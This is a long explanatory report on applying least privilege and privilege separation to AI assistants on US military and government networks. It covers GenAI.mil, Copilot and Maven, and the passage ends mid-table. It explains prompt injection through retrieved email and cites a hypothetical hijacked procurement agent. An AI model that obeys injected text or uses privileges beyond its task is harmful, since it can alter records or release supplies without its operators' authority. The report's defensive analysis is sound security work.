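# Privilege separation when general-purpose AI assistants enter military and government networks

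## Assistants, agents and the networks governments run

Privilege separation divides a computer system so that the part exposed to untrusted input holds few permissions and a small, carefully checked part holds the rest. Engineers developed it for programs that each do one job, such as mail servers. A mail server has to accept messages from strangers but doesn't need access to payroll records, and whoever sets it up can list in advance the permissions it needs.

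Governments are now putting AI assistants on their networks, and these are less predictable than earlier programs. An AI assistant is a product built on a large language model that answers requests in ordinary language across many kinds of work. One officer may ask it to summarise a legal opinion and the next may ask it to fill in a purchase form, so nobody can list beforehand all the data and systems it will need to access. These networks hold secrets, as well as the systems officials use to pay bills, order supplies and direct units.

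The fullest public record comes from the US Defense Department, also called the Department of War since 2025. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal where its staff can use commercial AI models. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*, reported 1.7 million users in September 2026. A day later, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million in one week, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

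### How a model calls a tool

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It can write an email but cannot send one on its own, because sending requires a connection to another computer system. Developers supply that connection through tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a document search or an ordering system.

The calling works in a loop. The account in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers from the company behind the Claude models, runs roughly as follows:

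1. The application sends the model the user's request, together with a description of each available tool and the inputs it takes.
2. The model's output is either a finished answer or a structured request, which consists of a tool's name and a filled-in set of inputs.
3. If it is a request, ordinary software picks out the inputs and runs the operation, such as a database query or a file write.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole thing back to the model. The loop then returns to the second step, and it normally ends when the output contains no more requests.

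Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." AWS, Amazon's cloud division, likewise says that for the models it hosts, application code executes the tool and passes the result back. So privileges of the kind a user account has belong to the software that carries out the request, not to the model. A developer can write that software to refuse some requests or hold them until a person has reviewed them.

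A customer who wants to inspect each tool call before it happens generally has to run the tool itself. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, for several rounds if needed, and the customer's application usually sees the calls only after they finish. AWS also has a server-side mode. Both companies are describing their commercial products in general, and a government installation may differ in the details, but the basic loop should be the same.

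The model works only from its context, the text that the application sends on each round. The context holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned so far. Anthropic's interface returns a tool's result in the same type of message that carries the user's own words. Markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing enforces that ranking the way an operating system enforces file permissions. The model can therefore follow a sentence in a retrieved email as if it were an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection.

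An agent is an assistant that also takes actions through tools, often several in a row without a person approving each one. It may use the same model that answers questions in a chat window. The differences are which tools the model can use and whether the software requires a person's approval before running them.

Officials use the word "agent" in different ways. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, has a fairly strict definition. Under it, generative AI makes content for people to use or act on, while an agentic system takes actions itself and runs "without continuous human intervention". The agencies list permission to act among an agent's key attributes.

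The Defense Department also applies the word "agent" to more modest tools. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, which announces a GenAI.mil feature that lets staff build their own agents, calls the products "custom AI assistants" in one sentence and "custom agents" in the next. The announcement promises multi-step tasks, but its examples are after-action reports, memos made from images, and apps that analyse financial data, all of which produce something for a person to read. Kelly (2026), a Google vice president announcing the same feature, describes a platform that needs little or no code and supports unclassified work. Staff had built more than 103,000 agents with it by mid-April 2026, less than five weeks after it became available, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). They had logged 1.1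 million sessions, or about eleven per agent. The count does not show how many of the 103,000 can change a record.

### The networks and their Impact Levels

The US military sorts its networks by how sensitive their contents are. *Network Services*, an older catalogue from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), lists the three that matter most here. NIPRNet carries unclassified material, some of it sensitive. SIPRNet carries information up to secret. JWICS carries top secret information, including sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that people with a top secret clearance can see only if they are also approved for its compartment.

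People use the networks less neatly than this suggests. JWICS began as a network for military intelligence. In the Department of War's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*, Suzanne White, then deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described users who treat it as "the daily system" and might stay on it rather than switch back and forth to SIPRNet. An assistant on JWICS would presumably handle a good deal of ordinary office work as well as intelligence.

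Special access programs are projects rather than networks. Their sponsors restrict access beyond what the classification alone requires, so a clearance at the right level is not enough to get in. Harper reported that James Mazol, a senior research official at the department, listed them after the three networks when he described where the department intends to put commercial models.

These assistants usually run in a cloud, often one a commercial company operates. The department grades clouds on a separate scale of Impact Levels. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) defines levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, and the table adds the label officials use for anything above level 6.

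| Impact Level | What the cloud may hold | How it connects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified information that needs no special control | The cloud provider's own internet connection |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records | A Defense Department access point, on the NIPRNet side |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | As for level 4 |
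| 6 | Classified information up to secret | Standalone, or joined to secret networks such as SIPRNet |
| 7 (semi-official) | Information above secret | No definition in the guide; JWICS is the closest match among the networks |

The step from 2 to 4 is bigger than it looks. At level 2 the department relies on the boundary protection and monitoring that the provider gives all its customers. From level 4 up, DISA in effect extends the department's own network boundary into the provider's infrastructure, and administrators must be US citizens, nationals or other "U.S. persons". Level 6 narrows the choice of cloud as well: only private clouds and those that serve the department or the federal government qualify. (The numbers skip because an earlier scheme had six levels and DISA dropped 1 and 3, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.)

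Level 7 is less clearly defined. DISA's guide excludes missions above secret and leaves them to other policies. An earlier edition had a section called "Beyond Level 6", but DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016) lists its removal, "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy". Journalists have had to explain the term themselves. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* says only that it "supports highly restricted data". The department used the label in its own announcement of those deals, so it evidently means something to insiders. But an outsider who reads that a company's models are cleared for IL7 cannot learn from DISA's guide what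 the company had to show. The label also leaves unclear where special access programs belong, since such a program can be secret or top secret.

The levels reflect more than secrecy. DISA combines the type of information with the harm that would follow if someone disclosed it, corrupted it or made it unavailable, and it tells program managers to emphasise corruption and unavailability. Level 5 includes unclassified national security systems, a category defined by what a system is for. But a level applies to a whole cloud environment, so a program that looks up stock figures and one that orders stock out of the warehouse can both run at level 5. An official must separately sign an authorization to operate before a particular system may run there.

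### Information and authority

Classification does not capture the difference between privilege and authority well. A privilege is a permission to read, change or trigger something on a computer system. Authority is what that privilege lets its holder bring about in the world. A supply record that lists forty generators in a depot shows the difference.

If a program reads the record and its answer reaches the wrong person, that person learns how many generators there are and where they are. The disclosure may be serious and can't be undone, but it doesn't move the generators.

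Changing the record is different because the harm comes through people who rely on it. If a program alters the forty to a four, no secret has escaped and the depot is unchanged, but a planner who trusts the figure may order thirty-six more generators or call off an exercise. Anyone who notices in time can put the number back.

Releasing the shipment puts generators on a truck. The program that releases it may need almost no information, perhaps only a request number, and correcting the database afterwards does not bring the truck back.

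Classification was designed for the first of these cases. It ranks documents by the damage their disclosure would do, and keeping secret material on a secret network is a sensible way to guard against disclosure. Classification helps much less with the third case, because an unclassified program that can release shipments may be able to do more harm than one that can only read a secret report.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical civilian version of the problem. An organisation sets up an agent to handle procurement, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then modify contracts and approve payments. Because the scenario is hypothetical, it does not show how often such attacks happen. The damage in it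 comes from what the agent was able to do, and does not depend on a secret leaking.

Information and authority are not always separate. A password is information, but it also carries the authority of the account it opens. A draft order is only text, but if an officer signs orders without reading them, whoever writes the drafts gains some of that officer's authority, regardless of the permission settings.

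### The headquarters assistant

An example will make it easier to keep track of all this. Imagine an assistant for a staff officer in a military headquarters. It is an invention and stands for no real product or installation, but each part of it is ordinary enough, and it will come back often. It has four tools:

- The mail tool returns messages from the officer's mailbox. It changes nothing. It does mean that text written by anyone who can send the officer a message may end up in the model's context.
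- The search tool returns passages from the headquarters' document store. How much it can find depends on whose permissions it runs with, which may be the officer's own or something much wider.
- The drafting tool writes an order and saves it in a folder. The order has no force until somebody with the authority to issue it does so.
- The supply tool submits requests to the supply system. A request can tie up stock and money, and if nothing further down the line stops it, a truck leaves a depot.

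Suppose the officer types a single sentence asking the assistant to check whether the fuel for next week's exercise has come through and to request it if not. The model's first output is a call to the mail tool. The software runs it and returns a message in which the supply office reports that it has no record of any request. The model's second output is a search for the exercise plan, which gives a quantity. The third is a call to the supply tool with the quantity, a delivery point and a date filled in.

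By then the context contains the operator's instructions, the officer's sentence, a colleague's email and several pages of a plan. The quantity should have come from the plan, but it could have come from the email, or the model could have got it wrong. The supply system receives the same neatly structured form in every case.

What happens next depends on the software's design. The software might file whatever the model produces, which is fast but in effect gives the model unchecked power to order fuel. It might compare the request with limits that the model cannot alter, such as a maximum quantity or a list of the units this officer supplies, but someone has to write those limits in advance. Or it might show the form to the officer and wait for approval, which takes up attention that the assistant was meant to save. The same choice about which privileges to give the model, the surrounding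 software or a person comes up for the other three tools, and for every real assistant that a government connects to its systems.

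## Which assistants run on which networks today

On the public record, the US military's most widely used assistants have fewer tools than the invented headquarters assistant. Most run on the unclassified network at Impact Level 5 and produce text for a person to read. The table lists the main assistants.

| Assistant | Where it runs | Available since | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Unclassified, level 5 | August 2025 | Mail, meetings and files |
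| Gemini on GenAI.mil | Unclassified, level 5 | December 2025 | Web search and uploaded files |
| ChatGPT Mil and Grok on GenAI.mil | Unclassified, level 5 | 31 August 2026 | Files and saved projects |
| Commercial models inside the Maven Smart System | Classified systems | Claude first; ChatGPT and Grok by September 2026 | Not public |

### The services' own tools and the 2025 contracts

The armed services had their own assistants before the department chose a department-wide platform. The Air Force Research Laboratory opened NIPRGPT, a chatbot for the unclassified network, as an experiment in 2024. The Army built CamoGPT. Some offices bought Ask Sage, a commercial product that offers models from several companies. Use was modest at first. James Mazol, the senior research official, estimated that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration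 began, Harper reported. Mazol called the earlier tools "homebrew, bespoke models".

Some of them are still in use. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in January that the Army had no plans to switch off CamoGPT, which has more specialised functions than the new platform. The Coast Guard still prefers its own tool, Ask Hamilton, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from SOAA, an association for special operations veterans. The other five branches have made GenAI.mil their preferred system.

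In July 2025, the department signed prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Because the contracts were for development, they do not establish what any soldier could use at the time. Biddle writes that the prototypes later became the basis for tools on classified networks.

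One of the released contracts covers OpenAI's deployment on those networks. A different document, an update that expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal, is in dispute. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes how OpenAI and the government signed a paper on 6 February 2026 agreeing to the update. The version the government released includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the released text was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

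### GenAI.mil

The Department of War opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. The launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), lists two features that bring outside text to the model. Retrieval-augmented generation looks up relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's context. Google Search meant that text posted by strangers on the public web could reach the model from the first day. Neither feature lets the model change a record.

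At launch, staff found a pop-up on their screens that read "I want YOU to use AI", and some had not heard of the project before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the workforce that he expected every member to "log in, learn it" and start using it at once (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

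In a January 2026 memorandum, the Navy made GenAI.mil its required platform for generative AI at Impact Level 5 and directed its commands to move to it by 30 April, Military Times (2026) reported. Navy guidance also forbids staff to enter personally identifiable information or protected health information. This is in effect a tighter limit than the department sets on the underlying cloud, since personnel records are a standard example of what even an Impact Level 4 cloud may hold.

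OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (February 2026) that a custom version of ChatGPT would join the platform. It became available on 31 August. In June, an OpenAI official still expected it in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), and a former defense official described the process of satisfying both DISA and the National Security Agency as "arduous". Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company, which the department calls Starshield AI in its announcements, arrived on the same day as ChatGPT.

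ChatGPT Mil offers "chat, files, projects, and custom GPTs", according to the Department of War release. A custom GPT is a saved set of instructions and reference files that colleagues can reuse. Grok's version has a similar feature, which the department calls playbooks, and lets users choose between faster and more thorough answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that ChatGPT Mil keeps the department's data inside its own environment and that OpenAI does not train models on it.

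The suggested uses are mostly clerical. An OpenAI official told Nextgov that military logisticians might use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates or draft transport requirements. Drafting a transport requirement is close to the headquarters assistant's fuel request, but a person still has to submit the draft. Officials from OpenAI and the department also told Nextgov that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat.

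The department has been adding material for the assistants to search. In June 2026 it moved GAMECHANGER, a search engine covering more than 50,000 defense policy documents, onto GenAI.mil, according to its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026). Because these documents are not live records, a wrong answer could mislead someone about a rule but would not alter a stock figure.

### How many people use it

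Official counts of GenAI.mil users rose quickly and then became confusing. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported one million unique users two months after launch. The figure was 1.3 million in May 2026 (Department of War, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*), 1.6 million in June (CDAO's announcement) and almost 1.7 million by 2 July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

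Mazol was still giving a total of 1.7 million users on 22 September. That same week, another official gave the figure Graham reported, more than 2 million weekly users. The two figures cannot both be right if they count the same thing, because the total should include everyone who used the platform that week. Mazol may have repeated an old number after ChatGPT and Grok had drawn in several hundred thousand new users since the end of August, or one official may have been counting people and the other accounts.

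Mazol also estimated daily use, which may be a more useful figure. He said about half a million people, out of a workforce of roughly three million, use generative AI "pretty much every day." If that is even roughly right, the platform is already part of ordinary staff work, whichever total is correct.

Computing power may limit further growth. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said at the same conference that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", and that the department needed to choose the right size of model for each job. Agents would add to the demand because each round of the tool-calling loop sends the whole conversation back to the model.

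### What the agents on GenAI.mil can do

The number of agents is harder to interpret than the number of users. Breaking Defense reported 103,000 agents in mid-April 2026. The May announcement referred to "hundreds of thousands of agents in only five months", although staff had only been able to build them since March. Harper still cited 100,000 in September. Staff may have built another hundred thousand agents in a couple of weeks, or the department may have started counting something else, such as copies shared with colleagues.

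Activity was low relative to those totals. Breaking Defense reports that staff were logging about 180,000 sessions a week, where a session is one person using one agent once. By May, 1.3 million people had used the platform, so this is roughly one session a week for every seven users.

Breaking Defense describes agents in general as programs that can act on instructions, for example by replying to emails or updating software. The popular ones on GenAI.mil mostly just draft staff paperwork, including estimates of what an operation would require, which a person is supposed to review. Kelly gives similar examples, such as notes for meetings, nominations for employee awards and checklists for large projects.

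The most detailed description of the platform comes from a user's review, DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. Silas Schaeffer, a contractor at the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, called the agent feature largely "a customizable chatbot builder". The user writes instructions, uploads reference documents and then chats with the result. Schaeffer set one up to write a brief on personnel recovery news every morning. It could draw on public sources and uploaded files, but it had no access to email or to SharePoint, the Microsoft system where many offices keep their documents. It could produce the brief but couldn't send it to anyone, including Schaeffer.

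This barely counts as an agent under the stricter definition that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use. It goes a step beyond ordinary chat because it runs on a schedule without a person present, but it only writes.

An unnamed US official described even more limited access in September 2026. "There's no API access to GenAI.mil. I can't build agents," the official said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The official also could not use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox, and said that tasks that took four hours on government systems took twenty minutes at home with a paid commercial assistant.

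Part of this conflicts with the other accounts. Schaeffer had built an agent and mentions that users were having trouble connecting to a newly released API, a programming interface that lets other software send requests directly to the model. The official may have meant agents that take actions, or may work somewhere that has not received these features. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own ‘custom AI assistants’* (2026) noted in March that the agent builder was tied to Gemini and that the department had not said whether it would work with other companies' models. The two users agree about the inbox.

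When people can reach the model only through the portal, the department decides which tools the model has. The API lets an office call the model from its own software and connect it to a database or an ordering system, so a list of the portal's features no longer shows everything the model can affect.

### The assistant that reads mail

Microsoft 365 Copilot has attracted less attention than GenAI.mil, but it is involved in more of an officer's daily work. Microsoft made it available in the Defense Department's level 5 version of Office 365 in August 2025 (Carlson, 2025, *New AI capabilities available for Government environments*). It summarises emails and drafts replies in Outlook, and its chat feature can use the customer's work files and meetings. The department has to buy a licence for each user. Microsoft did not say how many it had sold.

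Copilot therefore has close equivalents of three of the headquarters assistant's four tools: mail, search and drafting. At launch, it could not act elsewhere. Microsoft left web search off unless an administrator turned it on, and the military version had no agent functions.

Some of that has since changed. By April 2026 the military cloud had Analyst, an agent that examines data and produces charts, according to Jones's *Continuing our momentum* (2026). It did not yet have the tool for building new agents, which Microsoft had released only in its other government clouds. In July, Microsoft changed the status of *Copilot connectors are available for U.S. Department of Defense environment* (2026) from "in development" to "launched". Connectors let Copilot also read content from systems outside Microsoft's own products. Microsoft does not describe them as able to change anything in those systems.

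A user count is a poor guide to risk. GenAI.mil has far more publicity and probably far more users than Copilot, but a hostile email cannot reach its model unless somebody pastes or uploads it. Copilot reads the mailbox where such an email arrives.

### Secret and top secret networks

Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier company's model to run on the department's classified systems, through a partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir. The department dropped Anthropic in early 2026 after a dispute over permitted uses. In May it announced agreements with eight other companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to put their technology on its level 6 and level 7 networks.

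DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described the group as a mix of companies with proprietary models, open-source providers, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, so the number of companies is not a count of assistants. The announcement also concerned future deployment, for which the companies "will provide resources to deploy" their technology. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies already had authorization, and Federal News Network found no date for when the models would be available.

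The best evidence of live use came in September, when Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, and that everything running on Maven or other Palantir software had moved months earlier. He said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael was a party to the dispute with Anthropic, so the ranking deserves some scepticism. But users would need access to the models to compare their speed, so ChatGPT and Grok were presumably running in Maven by then. There is little public evidence of this kind for the other six companies.

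Andrew Mapes, Stanley's deputy, said in the spring that the department wanted GenAI.mil at levels 6 and 7 as well as 5. In late September Mazol still described the wider plan as something to come, saying "we're going to proliferate frontier models" to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programs. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have announced that GenAI.mil is open on any of them. This is only weak evidence that it isn't, since the department doesn't have to announce what it runs on a secret network.

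Much of the work on those networks would probably be as dull as on the unclassified side. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who used to work in the Pentagon's policy office, told DefenseScoop that the department is "a world of paper" and that staff spend much of their time filling out rigid forms and formatting talking points. Kahn also wanted users trained to resist automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems.

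### The Maven Smart System

Maven is a command system rather than a chatbot. The present version, which Palantir builds, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders follow a battle and direct their forces. The original project, which began in 2017, used image recognition to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 100,000 personnel were using Maven in September 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper. That figure includes all Maven users, and the number who use a language model inside it could be much smaller.

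Even so, a model in Maven is closer to the use of force than one on GenAI.mil. If ChatGPT Mil gets an after-action report wrong, the error is in a record of something that has already happened. A wrong summary in Maven may reach an officer who is deciding where to send a unit. Either mistake can matter even if the model cannot issue orders. It would matter a great deal whether the models in Maven can also call tools, such as one that assigns a task to a unit, but Michael's remarks did not cover that.

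In 2026 the department launched a related project, Agent Network, with US Indo-Pacific Command. CDAO plans to build a common framework first and deploy "initial targeting agents within the first year". The word "agent" is unhelpfully broad here too. Under CDAO's short description, it could mean a system that drafts a list for an analyst to check or one that passes its results straight to another system.

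### The office in charge

In August 2025, the deputy secretary had the Chief Digital and AI Office, which is behind most of this work, report to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents and job titles, and the office became the Super Intelligence Office. Stanley still runs it and said its programs would continue without interruption.

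CDAO also removed names from its website's leadership page, which had listed the program director for Maven and the deputies responsible for warfighting, intelligence, business systems and policy. By late November the page listed only Stanley and Mapes, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Department spokespeople would not confirm who was directing Maven. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury, the director named on the old page, had left the post and that several other senior jobs were empty.

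Outsiders, including the companies that supply the software, now have a harder time finding out who must decide which systems a model in Maven may connect to. New teams reorganise, so a name missing from a website does not mean that nobody is doing the job.

### Civilian agencies and other governments

Civilian US agencies often use the same products in different clouds. Two relevant ones are Microsoft's GCC, its basic government cloud, and GCC High, which has stricter security. Copilot reached federal customers in GCC High in December 2025, after the General Services Administration negotiated a discount for agencies (Nextgov, *Microsoft makes Copilot available to secure cloud customers*, 2025).

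These agencies got the more connected features before the military did. From August 2025, GCC customers could build agents that draw on Outlook, SharePoint and external systems, according to Carlson. By April 2026 they could also publish agents to colleagues through Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting software. An agency's administrators have to turn on agent building, so we can't infer from a feature's release date how many agencies use it.

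Other governments have bought some of the same software. NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in 2025 for the command that runs its military operations. The British government gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in a three-month trial at the end of 2024, mainly to measure how much time it saved them.

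## Least privilege and privilege separation

The rules for limiting what a program may do are much older than AI assistants, and many of them came out of military computing. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, because running separate machines was expensive. It could keep outsiders away with locked rooms and encrypted lines, but it had no reliable way to stop a legitimate user from writing a program that took over the machine and read everyone else's files.

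### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the Air Force by a consultant and a panel of specialists, proposed a remedy called the reference monitor. A reference is any attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device. The monitor checks every reference against a list of what the user or program may do. The list works like a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

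The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It runs on every reference, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The check can have no exceptions because if the system skips it for some programs, the system's security depends on those programs too. The check must also be small because an official can't certify it unless somebody can establish that it works in every case. In a companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equates "small enough" with "capable of being proved to be correct".

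Commercial systems of the time fell far short of this standard. Anderson's example was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined a user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check for most of the work the operating system did for the user. Treating the whole operating system as part of the checking mechanism didn't help either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to verify.

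The panel thought existing machines could safely serve people with different clearances if the system only answered set queries and cleared staff had built it, but not if users could write their own programs. General-purpose use was therefore the hard case long before language models. An officer who types requests in ordinary language to an assistant with tools is arguably closer to the programmer than to the person making a set query.

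A language model cannot serve as the reference monitor, because text in its context can change its behaviour and nobody can analyse a large model completely. A standing instruction that forbids large fuel orders may well make them rarer, but to meet Anderson's requirements, the ordinary software that runs the tools has to enforce the limit.

### Three principles from 1975

Three years after Anderson's study, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, three of which apply directly to assistants.

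**Least privilege** means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it applies even when there is no attacker. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when a privilege is misused. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the military's need-to-know rule as an example.

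**Complete mediation** is close to Anderson's rule against exceptions: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a modern version of this problem, also hypothetical, in which a customer-support agent receives broad access when it starts up and keeps relying on those stored approvals after an attacker has taken over one of its components.

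**Separation of privilege** means that, where feasible, a mechanism should need two keys. Different people or programs can then hold the keys, and no single accident or deception can open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, as do nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. For the headquarters assistant, the two keys to a large fuel request could be the completed form and the officer's approval.

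Saltzer and Schroeder said these principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules, so a design that violates one needs careful review but may still be acceptable.

### How OpenSSH divides its privileges

Privilege separation divides the program itself, unlike the similar-sounding two-key principle. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* how they divided OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to a computer over a network.

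In the old design, the program that handled each connection ran as the superuser, the Unix account that can do almost anything. It needed that power for a few operations, such as using the server's private key and opening a terminal for the user. But it also decoded whatever strangers sent it, so one mistake in the decoding code could give a stranger control of the machine.

The new design uses two processes, which are running programs that the operating system keeps apart. The unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. It runs under an account with no other use, and it sees an empty directory in place of the computer's files. The other process, called the monitor, keeps the superuser's power and acts only on requests from the unprivileged one. A login by password goes roughly like this:

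1. The unprivileged process sets up encryption with the visitor. This takes a signature made with the server's private key, so it asks the monitor to sign. The monitor returns the signature but never the key.
2. The unprivileged process passes on the visitor's user name, and the monitor looks up whether that person may log in.
3. It passes on the password, and the monitor reports whether it is correct.
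4. If the password is correct, the unprivileged process hands over its working data and exits. The monitor starts a replacement that has the privileges of the person who logged in and no others.
5. The replacement still has to ask the monitor for the few remaining privileged operations, such as opening a terminal.

The monitor tracks how far the login has progressed and accepts only the requests that belong to that stage. It accepts some requests only once and shuts down if it receives an invalid one.

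The monitor took 900 lines of code, but Provos and his co-authors found that 32% of the roughly 26,000 lines they counted, including outside libraries, still ran with special privilege. Cryptographic library code made up about half of this privileged code. In OpenSSH's own code, the privileged share was 25%. They estimated from these figures that about two thirds of future programming errors would not give an attacker extra privileges. The estimate assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code, which they acknowledged was a rough approximation.

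The record of actual flaws is better evidence. Provos and colleagues reviewed security holes in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including one in a third-party compression library, and found that privilege separation would have contained them. It also stopped two flaws that were unknown when they built it. It slowed a login with compression only slightly, from 0.775 to 0.777 seconds. Privilege separation is now mandatory, according to OpenSSH's documentation.

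Even with this design, an attacker who takes over the unprivileged process can open network connections from the machine or use up its resources. The attacker can also send malformed requests to the monitor to look for a bug, so the interface between the two processes needs the most auditing. After a user logs in, an attacker who controls the process has the same access as that user.

In an assistant, the model corresponds to the unprivileged process, and the software that runs the tools corresponds to the monitor. But OpenSSH's monitor makes easier checks, because a password is either correct or incorrect. The tool software can enforce a limit on a fuel request, but it has no comparable test for whether an exercise needs 9,000 litres.

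### Separation of duties and the federal controls

Separation of duties divides work among people so that, for instance, the clerk who orders fuel does not also approve the invoice. An organisation can have this without privilege separation. It can also have privilege separation alone, since one administrator may control both halves of a divided program.

For US federal systems, both ideas appear as numbered controls in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In Revision 5, published in 2020, control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify and document which duties of individuals need separating, and to "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties". The aim is to stop anyone from abusing the system without an accomplice. For example,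 the staff who manage access should not also manage the audit records.

An assistant can undermine separation of duties without breaking any rule about accounts. Suppose a clerk uses an assistant to fill in a request, and the approving officer uses the same assistant to check it. Two people are still responsible, but if both rely heavily on the assistant, the same mistake could get through both steps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving the agents themselves separate roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator". This limits what each agent can do, though two agents built on the same model may still misread a document in the same way.

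Control AC-6, on least privilege, requires organisations to allow users, and processes acting for them, only the authorised accesses "that are necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". Optional additions include logging the use of privileged functions, preventing chosen software from running with higher privileges than the person using it, and periodically reviewing whether people still need their privileges, at intervals the organisation chooses. A yearly review is much less useful for an assistant whose task can change with each instruction than for a job that changes slowly.

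### Deciding each request afresh

Zero-trust designs are meant to check access more often than older networks, which tended to check people at the edge and then trust them inside. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) compares the older approach to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area. Zero-trust designs assume that an attacker is already inside and aim for a least-privilege decision on each request. A component called the policy decision point decides whether to allow access, and a separate one, the policy enforcement point, opens or closes the connection.

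In practice, access checks can be looser than "each request" suggests. Under one of NIST's basic tenets, a system grants access by session and may have evaluated the requester only "sometime recently". Another tenet calls for continual re-evaluation, with a possible new authorization when, for instance, the user asks for a new resource.

The decision can depend on the user's identity, the condition of the device, the time of day and any unusual behaviour. These are good evidence of who is making a request but much weaker evidence of why. If the assistant submits an ordinary-looking fuel request from the right officer's account on a healthy laptop, the request will probably be approved, whether it was prompted by the officer or by a sentence in somebody's email.

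### Calculating the excess

The difficulty with general-purpose assistants can be put in a few symbols. Let *N(t)* be the set of privileges that task *t* needs. Least privilege grants exactly *N(t)*. An assistant meant for any task in a set *T* usually gets the union *U* of all those sets, meaning every privilege that at least one of the tasks needs. Its excess on a single task is whatever is left over:

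*E(t)* = *U* − *N(t)*

An invented example shows how the excess arises. Suppose the headquarters assistant has 20 privileges. Two let it read the officer's mailbox and a shared one. Twelve let it search one document collection each, two let it save drafts in one folder each, and four let it request fuel, food, spare parts and ammunition. Over a year, the officer's work requires each privilege at least once, so *U* contains all 20.

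| Task | Mail (of 2) | Search (of 12) | Drafting (of 2) | Supply (of 4) | Needed | Excess |
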